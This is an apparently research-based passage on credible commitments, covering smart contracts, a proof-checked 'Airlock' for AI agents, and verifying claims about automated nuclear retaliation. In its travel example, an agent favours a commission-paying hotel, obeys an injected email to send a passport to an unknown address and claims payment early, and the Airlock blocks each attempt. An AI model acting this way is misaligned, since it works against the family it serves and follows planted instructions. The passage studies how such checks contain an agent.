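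The method works for any rule and any property that the parties can state formally. In the earlier house sale, the buyer could commit to a hidden cap, prove that it is no higher than $16,000, and later prove that each refusal follows from the cap.

The two sides have to trust their software and the difficulty of the calculation, but not each other. Neither side may choose *g* and *h*, because a seller who knew how to turn one into the other could open the same commitment to different values.

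The proof also can't make the owner use the program. Canetti and colleagues' scheme ensures that the other party will learn of a breach, so that someone can punish it. This works poorly for a purchasing cap, because if the buyer ignores its program and pays $19,000 by hand, only the seller learns of the breach, and a seller who has made an extra $3,000 has little reason to punish it.

### Escrow and smart contracts

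Escrow can supply a penalty. In the house buyer's earlier bet, for example, the third party could hold the $5,000 from the start. A smart contract replaces the third party with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the program, and no single participant can easily change it.

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) encourage AI researchers to use these tools. Most of them worked for blockchain organisations, but they openly acknowledge the tools' weaknesses. Whoever runs the computers that order transactions can see other people's pending transactions and insert their own first. A contract also acts on whatever information it receives, true or false. The house buyer and seller could record a price of $16,000 and settle the other $3,000 in cash, and the contract would return the deposit.

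Many systems treat participants as honest and punish them if someone later proves they cheated. The threat of losing a $5,000 deposit deters a fraud worth $4,000 but not one worth $40,000, and Sun and colleagues mention a $20 million loss to an attacker who exploited such an imbalance. The alternative is to attach a cryptographic proof to every computation. In 2023, adding these proofs made a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, run 10 to 20 times slower.

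### Arbitrators and networks of trust

A human intermediary can also hold a secret or a deposit. Canetti and colleagues retell how the German poet Goethe tried to find out how much a publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that much.

Leskelä considers how advanced AI systems might make believable commitments without such a lawyer. The taxonomy covers transparent designs, central arbitrators, networks of trust, simple automated devices, delegates with incentives of their own, and reputation. Like a promise made in instalments, reputation fails against someone who waits for the largest opportunity to cheat.

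A central arbitrator would be a much more powerful AI system that judged whether other systems meant what they said. If several rivals built it together, none could easily bias it in secret. They might also find it more acceptable because it would not need to punish anyone. But even a far more capable system might not be able to read another system's intentions directly, and would then have to look for clues in that system's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the systems it judged grew, and Leskelä is unsure whether the gains from better agreements would justify the resources it would need.

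A network of trust spreads this work among many agents. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have dealt with each other before, A and C can reach an agreement through B. Reliability falls quickly as a chain grows. If each link is 90% reliable and errors are independent, a two-link chain is 81% reliable and a five-link chain about 59%. The promise of restraint in the earlier military example needed a credibility above 0.9, so even a two-link chain would fall short.

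Simple automated devices are easier for outsiders to understand, but they can't express complicated agreements, and a clever owner may still find a way around them. Leskelä concludes that they suit destructive threats better than trade.

Most other methods suit promises better than threats because the methods need the counterparty's help. A party that hopes to benefit from a promise will gladly check signatures and appoint an arbitrator. The target of a threat has no reason to do so, and may be better off if the threatener knows it hasn't checked. Leskelä adds that a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. An arbitrator built by both parties could likewise refuse to certify extortion.

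### A contract that checks every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) combines several of these tools in a system that checks an agent's actions without trying to establish what the agent wants or how it thinks. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use certain tools. It must attach to each request a mathematical proof that the action would keep to the agreed clauses. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

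In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which might favour hotels that pay the agency commission. Both sides use attestation to check that the Airlock is running the right software, and then sign these terms:

| Part of the contract | Terms |
|---|---|
| Budget | No more than 2,000 euros in commitments, including fees |
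| Passport | Disclosed only to the designated consulate |
| Hotels | A recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Payment to the agency | 300 euros, separate from the budget, which the Airlock holds in escrow |
| Success | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| Failure | A refund if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

The parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews, because a computer can't calculate whether a hotel is good. The Airlock records each rating, and asking again with the same evidence returns the same rating.

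The agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the request. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. It gives up and books the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros.

Later the agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and it tries to obey. The Airlock can't detect that the email is a trick, but it blocks the attempt because the address isn't the consulate's. The agent also tries to claim its 300 euros too early and fails because the visa is still pending. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that the job is done and the Airlock releases the money, which the family can't withhold.

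### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove, since a dishonest agent might otherwise prove something true but irrelevant. The agent must prove that the clauses hold during and after the action, in every situation consistent with what it can see and for every result that the tool's description allows.

For a payment, this comes down to simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed *b* euros and wants to authorise up to *q* more, it must prove that

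*b* + *q* ≤ 2,000.

After the first booking, it can commit another 1,100 euros. The payment tool records each commitment before sending the instruction to the payment company, because the company might charge the account before the Airlock receives a reply.

A fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros a night, would also protect the budget, but it would forbid spending 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others, even though that totals only 1,900. With proofs, the agent can choose any plan that keeps to the contract.

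A proof can be hard to find but is easy to check, so the untrusted agent has to find it and can't act without one. The world may change while the agent works on a proof, so each proof must allow for a stated number of routine steps that the Airlock takes in the meantime. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents can find proofs in time, or what resources this would take in practice.

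### What the contract guarantees

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes for any agent, including one actively trying to break them. The agency receives the escrow only if the goal has been met, and the Airlock must begin either the payment or the refund by the deadline.

They do not guarantee that the agent will do anything useful. It might never book a hotel, and a valid request might never run. The system is good at preventing forbidden actions, but the only desired action it can ensure is starting the refund on time. It is therefore better suited to promises of restraint than to threats, since a threat is a claim that something will happen.

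The guarantees also depend on the tools, the hardware and the wording of the clauses. Each tool's description must cover everything the tool might do. If the payment company lets a merchant charge more than the authorised limit, the family could spend over 2,000 euros even though every proof was correct. The records must also stay accurate. Unless a hotel is bound to hold a room it has confirmed, it could cancel later, and the agent might be paid for a booking that no longer exists.

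On the hardware side, the checker must accept only valid proofs, the Airlock must run as designed, and the agent must have no other way to act. The parties rely on attestation for some of this, so they are also exposed to its weaknesses.

A contract's wording can fail even if everything else works. The contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. A hotel might write its description to win a high rating from the AI model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to look for absurd outcomes that a draft would allow, but the parties still have to decide whether the clauses match their intentions.

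None of these assumptions concerns the agent's character or intelligence. The agency could replace its agent with a more capable or more devious one, and the family would not need to check anything again. A counterparty does not need to inspect an agent if it can inspect the mechanism through which the agent must act. It does not have to interpret a neural network, because the network only proposes actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction using road safety, where society trains drivers but also relies on traffic lights and speed cameras.

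### An owner who goes around the mechanism

A guarantee about what a program must do is weak when the party making the commitment owns the machine, because that party can act outside the program. Suppose the house buyer puts its purchasing program in an Airlock with a clause that forbids paying more than $16,000. The seller checks the program and is satisfied that it can't break the clause. If the seller then asks for $19,000, the buyer can still pay it from a different bank account.

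The Airlock worked perfectly, but it controlled only one account. Ciliberto and colleagues show that rewriting the tools' descriptions can't close such a gap. If the descriptions ignore what someone can do outside the Airlock, the proofs no longer apply to the real world. If they allow for every possible outside action, including ones that break the contract, the agent can't prove that any request is safe, so the Airlock blocks every request.

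In the invented figures from the start, the five claims about a machine gave a credibility of 0.36. If the Airlock raised the first three (the machine exists, is on and follows the stated rule) to 0.99 each, but left the chance that nobody overrides the machine at 0.8 and the chance that it works at 0.9, credibility would rise to 0.70. That is still below the 0.75 at which the seller gives way. If a penalty for outside payments also raised the chance that nobody overrides the machine to 0.86, credibility would just reach that threshold.

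An owner who controls the computer might also shut down the old Airlock and start one with looser clauses. Attestation at signing shows only what is running then, and the guarantees end when the contract closes. A new attestation would reveal the change, but perhaps too late. The defence is to give the original software sole control of something valuable, such as the only key to an escrow account, so that a replacement can't reach it.

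Cutting the power affects the parts of the travel contract differently. The passport stays where it is, and the agent can't make new bookings. The 2,000 euro limit still holds because the Airlock recorded every commitment in advance. But nobody gets the 300 euros, since the Airlock can't pay the agency or refund the family.

Ciliberto and colleagues mention a partial remedy for interruptions, a permission that expires unless the Airlock keeps renewing it. A bank could hold the escrow on these terms and return it to the family if the renewals stopped. The same method works for any promise that would still be kept if the machine stopped working. It doesn't work for a threat, because an owner who wants to back down only has to switch the machine off. Another person or device could punish the counterparty if the machine stopped, but the threat would then depend on them.

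### Money and missiles

These tools work best when controlling an asset means controlling a piece of information. Whoever holds the only key to a digital account controls the money in it, so a mechanism that holds the key can enforce a promise about that money. The tools work less well for a missile, because its owner may be able to rewire it, move it or fire it by hand.

| Declaration | What a checked mechanism can enforce | What remains outside it |
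|---|---|---|
| "Our agent will spend no more than 2,000 euros from this account" | Every payment from the account | The owner's other accounts |
| "You will lose your deposit if you miss the deadline" | The transfer of a deposit it already holds | Whether the report of a missed deadline is true |
| "Our launch software will block a first strike" | Orders that pass through the software | Manual launches, and missiles that use other software |
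| "Our missiles will launch if you destroy our capital" | The rule for issuing the order | Sensors, power, communications, missiles and anyone able to interfere |

The mechanism can carry out a threat to take the deposit almost by itself, because the counterparty has already handed the deposit over. The counterparty must first agree to do this, which it might do as part of a wider bargain but would be very unlikely to do for an extortionist.

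The mechanism can guarantee a promise not to strike first only if it controls every missile, so the rival would have to be sure that it had found every launcher. A threat to retaliate needs far less coverage, since a few missiles under the machine's control might be enough to deter. But launching those missiles after a nuclear attack requires working sensors, power and communications, and no proof about software can guarantee that these will work.

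Cryptography can narrow what a rival needs to examine. A government could commit to a hidden launch program and prove that the program orders retaliation if the capital is destroyed, without disclosing the sensor thresholds that an attacker might exploit. Attestation could then show that a particular chip was running that program. The rival would still need some form of physical inspection to learn whether the chip was connected to a missile.

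## Checking a state's claim about an automated military system

Physical inspection works well for missiles. Inspectors can measure a missile and its launcher, satellites can photograph them, and building another missile takes months. The program that controls the launch has no outward signature. Two bunkers can contain the same computers, one running a program that fires only on an officer's order and the other a program that fires automatically, and a camera would record no difference. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a workshop proceedings, explains that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

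Inspectors who count a state's missiles can still be fairly sure of the number a month later, but the state can replace an automated system's program as soon as they leave. Surprise visits help little if the state can restore the approved program before inspectors get from the gate to the system.

Many weapons can operate either under an operator's control or automatically. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes the close-in systems that defend ships against missiles, which have one mode in which an operator decides when to fire and another in which they fire automatically. An enemy looking at the gun cannot tell which mode it is in. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, suggests that a military could show determination in a crisis by openly switching its weapons to autonomous operation. An opposing fleet that heard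 the announcement could not see whether the weapons had been switched.

In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examines how autonomous weapons affect deterrence. According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focuses on their greater speed and the loss of human control, and also considers the uncertainty created by programming that outsiders cannot read. A rival that can't tell whether autonomy is switched on has to prepare as if it were, because an autonomous opponent would act faster. It may then put its own weapons into automatic mode, even if people controlled every weapon it was facing.

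Inspectors would also need to agree on what to look for. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Under the most cited definition, from the US Department of Defense, a system is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. By that test the naval gun is autonomous even while a sailor controls it. An inspector might be able to establish what a weapon can do, but a rival in a crisis wants to know which mode it is in.

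### Proving that people are absent, or that they are present

A government might claim that a machine will act without people, or that people will always decide. The first claim is true only if at least one automatic route from a sensor to a missile works and nobody can stop it. An inspector could follow that route from end to end and then search for hidden off switches. The second claim is true only if no automatic route exists anywhere, so the inspector has to check every route from a sensor to a missile.

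Suppose a rival is 99% sure that each route needs a person's approval, and its errors about different routes are independent. It can then be about 90.4% sure of the whole claim with ten routes, and about 81.8% sure with twenty. The promise of restraint in the earlier military example needed a credibility above 0.9, so it would not be credible enough for an arsenal with more than ten separate routes.

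Evidence of human control, such as a staffed control room, makes a claim of automatic retaliation less believable, and vice versa. Under the earlier thresholds, a 0.3 chance that nobody has to approve a launch is enough to deter a rival, but the remaining 0.7 chance of human control is too low to reassure it. A government can therefore deter a rival while leaving it uncertain, but has to provide evidence of human control to reassure it.

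A government that wants to both threaten and reassure a rival can be hurt by the rival's doubt about whether it can override its automated system. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy may make a threat more credible if the owner can signal it, but may ruin reassurance if the owner can't reverse the decision or the adversary is unsure whether it can. A rival that suspects the system can be switched off discounts the threat, while one that suspects it can't may doubt that yielding will save it.

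### What governments have promised about human control

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists four nuclear powers that have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons: the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China. Their pledges differ in scope.

| Date | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, United Kingdom and France | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
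| October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for such actions when a president decides to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |

The wording in the US government's October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review applies to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement is narrower. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the 2024 statement was not really an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting.

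None of these pledges keeps AI out of the wider command system. Chris McGuire, another former official, told ChinaTalk that AI has to be throughout that system, including in early warning, and that the restriction applies to the decision to use the weapons. Software could therefore detect an attack and recommend targets while a president made the final choice. McGuire also expects people to delegate many decisions once nuclear weapons have been launched. The US Congress went further in a defence authorisation act, which refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out a nuclear decision. Vaddi thinks this could require each commander, as well as the president, to approve a launch.

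A rival might assume the pledges rule out more than they do. If Perimeter worked as Hoffman describes, with officers in a bunker carrying out the launch, it had a human in the loop, even though no national leader would have made the decision. And a pledge about AI alone would not forbid the crewless trigger that Soviet engineers designed, since it could work without AI, using sensors and a fixed rule.

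Russia has made no equivalent pledge. On 5 October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said that Russia consistently stresses the human role in military AI, according to Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026). His statement is an academic's description of policy and does not bind Russia. Two weeks later, Oleg Postnikov, head of the ministry's arms control department, opposed an immediate ban on lethal autonomous weapons and said existing law was sufficient, according to Vesti.ru's *В МИД России прокомментировали возможность запрета боевых систем с ИИ* (2026).

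A pledge seemed possible in November. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that the three countries were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command before a summit in Shenzhen. The declaration their presidents issued there on 19 November promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) does not mention AI. Vladimir Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said he saw no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Russia also has a reason to avoid a clear pledge,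 because a believable promise of human control would weaken any threat that relies on the Dead Hand.

The existing pledges include no way to check compliance. Nearly 40% of all arms control agreements also have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026). The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, but such verification has been declining for thirty years.

### Where evidence could come from

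Governments could look for evidence in six places. Some of the methods are already used for other purposes, but no nuclear power is known to have let a rival use the more intrusive ones on its launch system.

| Method | Beliefs it best supports | What already exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting command procedures | The rule is as stated; nobody will override it | Published doctrine and laws | Letting a rival read launch orders |
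| Observed exercises | The machine exists; it works | Foreign observers at ordinary manoeuvres | Letting a rival set the conditions of a launch test |
| Records of human decisions | The rule is as stated | Logs for a military's own use | Logs that a rival can check |
| Monitored hardware | It is switched on; the rule is as stated | Attestation on commercial chips | Monitors on launch computers |
| Exchanges of information | The machine exists; the rule is as stated | Agreements on incidents between warships | A similar agreement for autonomous systems |
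| Intelligence collection | The machine exists; it works | Satellites, intercepted signals, observation flights | A reliable way to detect a program's mode from outside |

Inspectors could begin by reading the written orders for what a launch crew must do when a warning arrives. They would then watch the crew rehearse the procedure and mark every point where it stops until a person acts. If people always decide, every route to a launch should contain such a point. If a machine is supposed to act alone, inspectors would look for a route without one and check that there are no instructions for calling off the launch. A government can evade this check by keeping a second set of orders hidden. For decades, American commanders held secret authority to retaliate, which the US government could have left out of any manual it showed inspectors.

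Observers can test such a claim in an exercise. If the state claims that the system retaliates automatically, the crew could leave the control room while observers feed a simulated attack into the sensors and check whether a launch order reaches an unarmed missile. If the state claims that humans control the system, the crew would stay, receive a convincing warning and refuse to act, and no order should go out. Sacks argues that revealing a new autonomous weapon at a large exercise may deter a rival more than hiding it, partly because the rival will suspect that the owner has others.

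The refusal test has a serious gap because it could miss an automatic route that works only after its owner enters a code, which the owner might never do in front of visitors. Simulated attacks also differ from real ones. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train early-warning algorithms on simulated data, since there is no large record of nuclear attacks. A system might therefore pass an exercise that resembles its training and still fail in a war.

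Records of decisions could show whether people exercise judgement or just approve whatever the system recommends. The officer's answer to each recommendation would go into a log with a time and a signature, and the system's owner would send the rival a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each day. The rival could later ask to see selected entries and check that nobody had rewritten them. These records would matter for decision-support systems, which Erskine and Miller (2026) describe in *Computer says, "war"?* as advising people who still make the final decision on whether to use force. They warn that people tend to trust and follow a computer's output.

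Refusals are the most informative entries in a log of officers' responses to the system's recommendations. If officers approve all 1,000 recommendations, the log doesn't show whether the advice was good or the officers obeyed blindly. If supervisors secretly insert 50 false alarms and the officers reject 45, the officers are probably thinking for themselves. The system's owner could cheat by warning the officers about the test or by leaving a second system out of the log.

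There was a real refusal of this kind in 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. Horowitz recounts that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction to his superiors. Releasing the record would have given Washington good evidence that a person stood between the warning system and any decision to launch, but it would also have revealed that Soviet warnings were unreliable.

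With monitored hardware, an inspector could check wiring instead of software. If the owner claimed that people always make the launch decision, the launch circuit could have a physical gap that only a hand-turned key could close, and inspectors could seal the cabinet around it. If the owner claimed that nobody could intervene, inspectors would look for a sealed circuit with no input for a stop command. Between visits, the chips could attest to which program they were running. These checks give the most direct evidence that a machine is on and follows the stated rule, but an owner could bypass the cabinet with another cable or cut the power.

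The removal of a capability is easier to check than a promise not to use it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make a forbidden act difficult or impossible. If a government had only one relay that could launch missiles without their crews' involvement, it could dismantle the relay in front of inspectors, though the inspectors would still have to trust that it was the only one. A threat is harder to guarantee, because the owner would have to remove every means of stopping the machine while keeping it in working order.

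Exchanges of information are less demanding for the participants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues for a consensus on levels of autonomy and more openness about planned weapons. Governments would have to start with definitions because, as Lonergan notes, the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum for sharing information about deployed systems that use machine learning. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships.

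A government could leave its most important system off the list it shares with a rival, so the list is not credible on its own. But every detail gives the rival something to check against its own intelligence, which makes a detailed lie riskier than a vague one.

Intelligence collection is the only method that does not need the owner's cooperation. It can show that hardware exists and that parts of it work, but the rules the system follows are harder to detect. For example, American trackers watched Perimeter's 1984 test without learning that one missile had launched the other. Even the existence of large hardware can remain in doubt. Putin spoke in 2018 about an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, and Horowitz still describes a controversy over whether it exists. Better technology might not settle such questions, because the owner can use it too. Lonergan summarises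 Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective.

Together, the methods could raise a machine's credibility a good deal. In the invented figures from the start of the report, the five beliefs multiply to 0.36. Suppose intelligence and shared information raise the probability that the machine exists from 0.8 to 0.95, and monitored hardware raises the probability that it is on from 0.7 to 0.9. Suppose also that procedures and exercises raise the probabilities that the rule is as stated and that the machine works from 0.9 to 0.95 each. If the probability that nobody will override the machine stays at 0.8, credibility rises to about 0.62. Even perfect evidence on the other four beliefs would raise it only to 0.8, and a hidden override is the hardest thing for these methods to rule out.

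### Inspection that helps an attacker

All this assumes the owner lets inspectors in. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state often has good reason to refuse. Monitoring has to make a state's weapons transparent enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but not so transparent that a rival learns how to attack it. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though a verified deal would cost them less. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

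The trade-off is especially severe for a retaliation system, because its sensors and communication links are both what proves the claim and what an attacker would want to disable. In the earlier disclosure example, American planners would attack if they put the chance of Soviet retaliation below 0.1, and they put it at 0.05 without the machine. If *b* is their belief that the machine is real and *w* is the chance that it would survive their countermeasures and work, the chance of retaliation is

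0.05 + 0.95*bw*.

Inspection raises *b* and lowers *w*. The next table uses invented figures for four levels of access.

| What inspectors see | Belief that it is real (*b*) | Chance that it would work (*w*) | Chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| The command rockets | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| The rockets and the trigger rule | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Everything, including sensor sites and cable routes | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.098 |

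Letting the planners see the rockets strengthens deterrence, but each further disclosure weakens it. In the last row, the planners are certain that the machine is real, and they attack because they know how to disable it.

This result depends on what an attacker can do with the information. If the machine had so many sensors and links that full knowledge of them reduced *w* only to 0.3, complete inspection would leave the chance of retaliation at 0.335, higher than in any row of the table. Redundancy therefore makes a system both harder to destroy and easier to verify.

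Proving a claim of human control creates a different danger. To show that people always decide, a government has to reveal who they are and how their orders reach the missiles, and an attacker then knows whom to kill and which links to cut. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared this kind of strike, so proving human control may give a government with the same fear more reason to automate.

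Countries that are confident their forces would survive a first strike can be more open. Horowitz argues that they are also less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems. If that is right, verification of human control would be easiest to arrange in the countries that least need it. McGuire says in ChinaTalk that the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leaders and trusts its officers to follow a launch order, while Russia trusts its people less and so has more reason to want an automated system.

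Sampling could reduce the trade-off. Suppose an owner declares 20 relay stations, 4 of which are fake, and a rival picks some at random to inspect. Inspecting 2 stations gives a 37% chance of finding a fake and exposes a tenth of the network, while inspecting 5 gives a 72% chance and exposes a quarter. The owner could protect mobile stations by moving them after each visit. It could not easily move a bunker or a buried cable, so it would probably refuse to include those in the sample, even though a rival trying to rule out an override would most want to inspect them.

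## Bluffs that are believed and real systems that are doubted

A counterparty that can't inspect the one cable it cares about has to guess whether the machine exists, so it may believe a bluff or doubt a real system.

A bluff is a declaration that the sender knows to be false, even if nobody believes it. A misperception is a mistaken belief about a commitment, and it can arise without any attempt to deceive. There are four possible cases, because the declared system may or may not be real and the counterparty may or may not believe that it is.

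| | Counterparty believes in the machine | Counterparty doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is real and switched on | The threat can work as its owner intended | The counterparty may cross the line and set the machine off |
| Machine is absent or switched off | The counterparty gives way, or arms itself, because of a threat that is empty | The declaration changes nothing and may damage the sender's reputation |

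Rivals can misjudge a system even when nobody is bluffing. Perimeter was real, but American leaders did not take it into account because Moscow had not told them about it. An owner that honestly declares a system can also mislead a rival by switching it off years later without saying so. Some cases are hard to place in the table. For example, when Medvedev alluded to Perimeter in 2025 by its nickname, the Dead Hand, outsiders could not tell whether it was on.

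### Why rivals misstate what they know

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, since both sides lose something in a war and a settlement could give them the same result with smaller losses. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whether or not it won. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives them more than that. If each is certain that it would win, both expect fighting to be worth 80, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

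The two governments could clear up such a disagreement by sharing what they know, but they have reasons not to. A state can win concessions by exaggerating its strength or resolve. It can also conceal its strength to protect a war plan or avoid looking like an aggressor. The owner of a retaliation machine has reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal, because it wants its rival to believe in the machine but not to learn how to disable it.

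Fearon also shows why a rival learns nothing from an announcement that a state can make without sacrificing or risking anything. Suppose state A decides how much territory to seize after hearing what state B says it would fight for. If some statement led A to seize less, B would make that statement whether or not it meant to fight. A can work this out, so it seizes the same amount whatever B says. The result changes if B must sacrifice or risk something to make the announcement, or if the two states deal with each other often enough to build reputations.

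An honest warning can fail for the same reason. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but a bluffing Russia would have sent the same message, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days before the warning, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

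In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. With the figures above, Japan would have accepted no less than 30, and a Russia that was 95% sure of winning would have accepted no less than 75. Together, these demands exceed 100. Japan knew much more than Russia about how the Japanese army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat the attack.

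*War Is in the Error Term* replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A government may therefore doubt a real system for decades without triggering it, in which case nobody will discover the mistake.

### How many governments can bluff

Suppose that governments lose nothing by declaring a machine, that one in five has one, and that a real machine acts with probability 0.9 when a rival crosses the line. Governments without a machine would do nothing. If every government declares one, the rival should put the chance of the declared action at 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

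A rival that yields whenever the probability that a threat is real exceeds 0.1 will give way to every government that claims to have a machine, so those without one can safely bluff. If the rival's threshold is 0.5, it will resist them all, including the one in five whose threat is real.

Some bluffs could succeed even against the more stubborn rival if most bluffers kept quiet. When a share *s* of the governments without machines declare one, the rival's belief after hearing a declaration is

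0.18/(0.2 + 0.8*s*),

which falls to 0.5 when *s* reaches 0.2. At most one bluffer in five can therefore declare before belief falls too low. But nothing holds the bluffers to that number. As long as declarations work, each of them gains by making one, and they continue until the rival stops yielding. Audience costs might discourage some of them. Otherwise the bluffers ruin the threat for the honest owner, whose machine would act nine times in ten but whose declaration earns a belief of only 0.18.

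How much bluffing a threat can withstand depends on how destructive the threat is. In the next table, the rival's gain from crossing the line stays at 10, while the loss the rival suffers if the machine acts varies.

| Loss if the machine acts | Rival yields above | Real machines needed if everyone declares | Bluffers who can declare if one government in five has a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 0.01 | 1.1% of governments | All |
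| 90 | 0.10 | 11% | All |
| 10 | 0.50 | 56% | 20% |
| 3.3 | 0.75 | 83% | 5% |

A rival facing a loss of 990 should yield even if only one declaration in ninety comes from a government with a machine. Bluffs can be most common when the threat is most destructive, because the rival yields even when it believes most declarations are false. Far fewer firms can bluff about a purchasing cap before suppliers stop yielding, because a supplier loses little by testing the claim.

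Two things limit the advantage. First, few governments would build a machine that could destroy them by accident. If only one in two hundred had done so, a rival's belief that the machine is real would be 0.0045, too low to make it yield to even the largest threat in the table. Second, yielding invites further demands. If the rival expects ten demands and would lose 10 by yielding to each, resisting now saves it 100. If the threatened loss is 90, the belief needed to make it yield then rises from 0.1 to 0.53, so a belief of 0.18 is no longer enough.

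### What each mistake costs

Doubting a real machine can be disastrous. Suppose a government would gain 10 by crossing a line if the machine did nothing, but lose 90 if it acted. If the government thinks the chance of the machine acting is 0.05, crossing looks worth 5 on average. If the chance is really 0.9, crossing is worth −80. The machine's owner suffers too, because the machine failed to prevent the attack and the owner now faces whatever follows the retaliation.

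A believed bluff causes harm more slowly. A rival that backs down once will try to avoid doing so again, and may build more weapons, attack, or build an automated system of its own.

A state could attack early if it thinks its rival's machine is not yet on. In Fearon's analysis, a peaceful division lasts only while neither side can do better by attacking. Suppose a state holds half of what is in dispute. If it attacked, it would win everything with probability 0.6, and its losses from fighting would equal 0.15 of the total. Attacking is therefore worth 0.45, less than the half it already holds, so it keeps the peace. Then its rival announces that a machine will be ready next month, though no such machine exists. If the state believes the announcement and expects the machine to force its share down to 0.4, it does better to attack now.

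Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way about military advantage alone. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, they raised the issue late in the crisis and weighed it against the political disadvantages of appearing to start the war. A false announcement is more likely to narrow the range of possible settlements than to cause an attack by itself.

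If a rival responds to a bluff by building a real machine, the bluff has created a real risk of accidental launch. A machine with a 1% chance per year of launching by mistake has an almost 10% chance of doing so within ten years. If the bluffer then builds a real machine to keep up, the chance that at least one of the two launches by mistake rises to about 18%, and either launch could set off the other machine. A government also cannot easily negotiate its way out of a bluff, because it has no machine to dismantle in front of inspectors.

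### Misread rules and the false alarm of 1983

A rival may believe in the machine and still misread its trigger rule. The computer in the Estonian scenario reacts to a deployment of strike aircraft. A NATO general might take this to mean aircraft heading for Russian forces, while the software counts any squadron that moves to a forward base. The general could then set off the machine with a precaution. (British respondents feared accidents more when a computer was in control.)

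A rival that thinks the line that triggers the system is closer than it is will be too cautious, and the owner has little reason to correct the mistake. An owner who wants the rival to keep well back may even encourage it, so the rival has reason to suspect that the real line is further away than the declared one.

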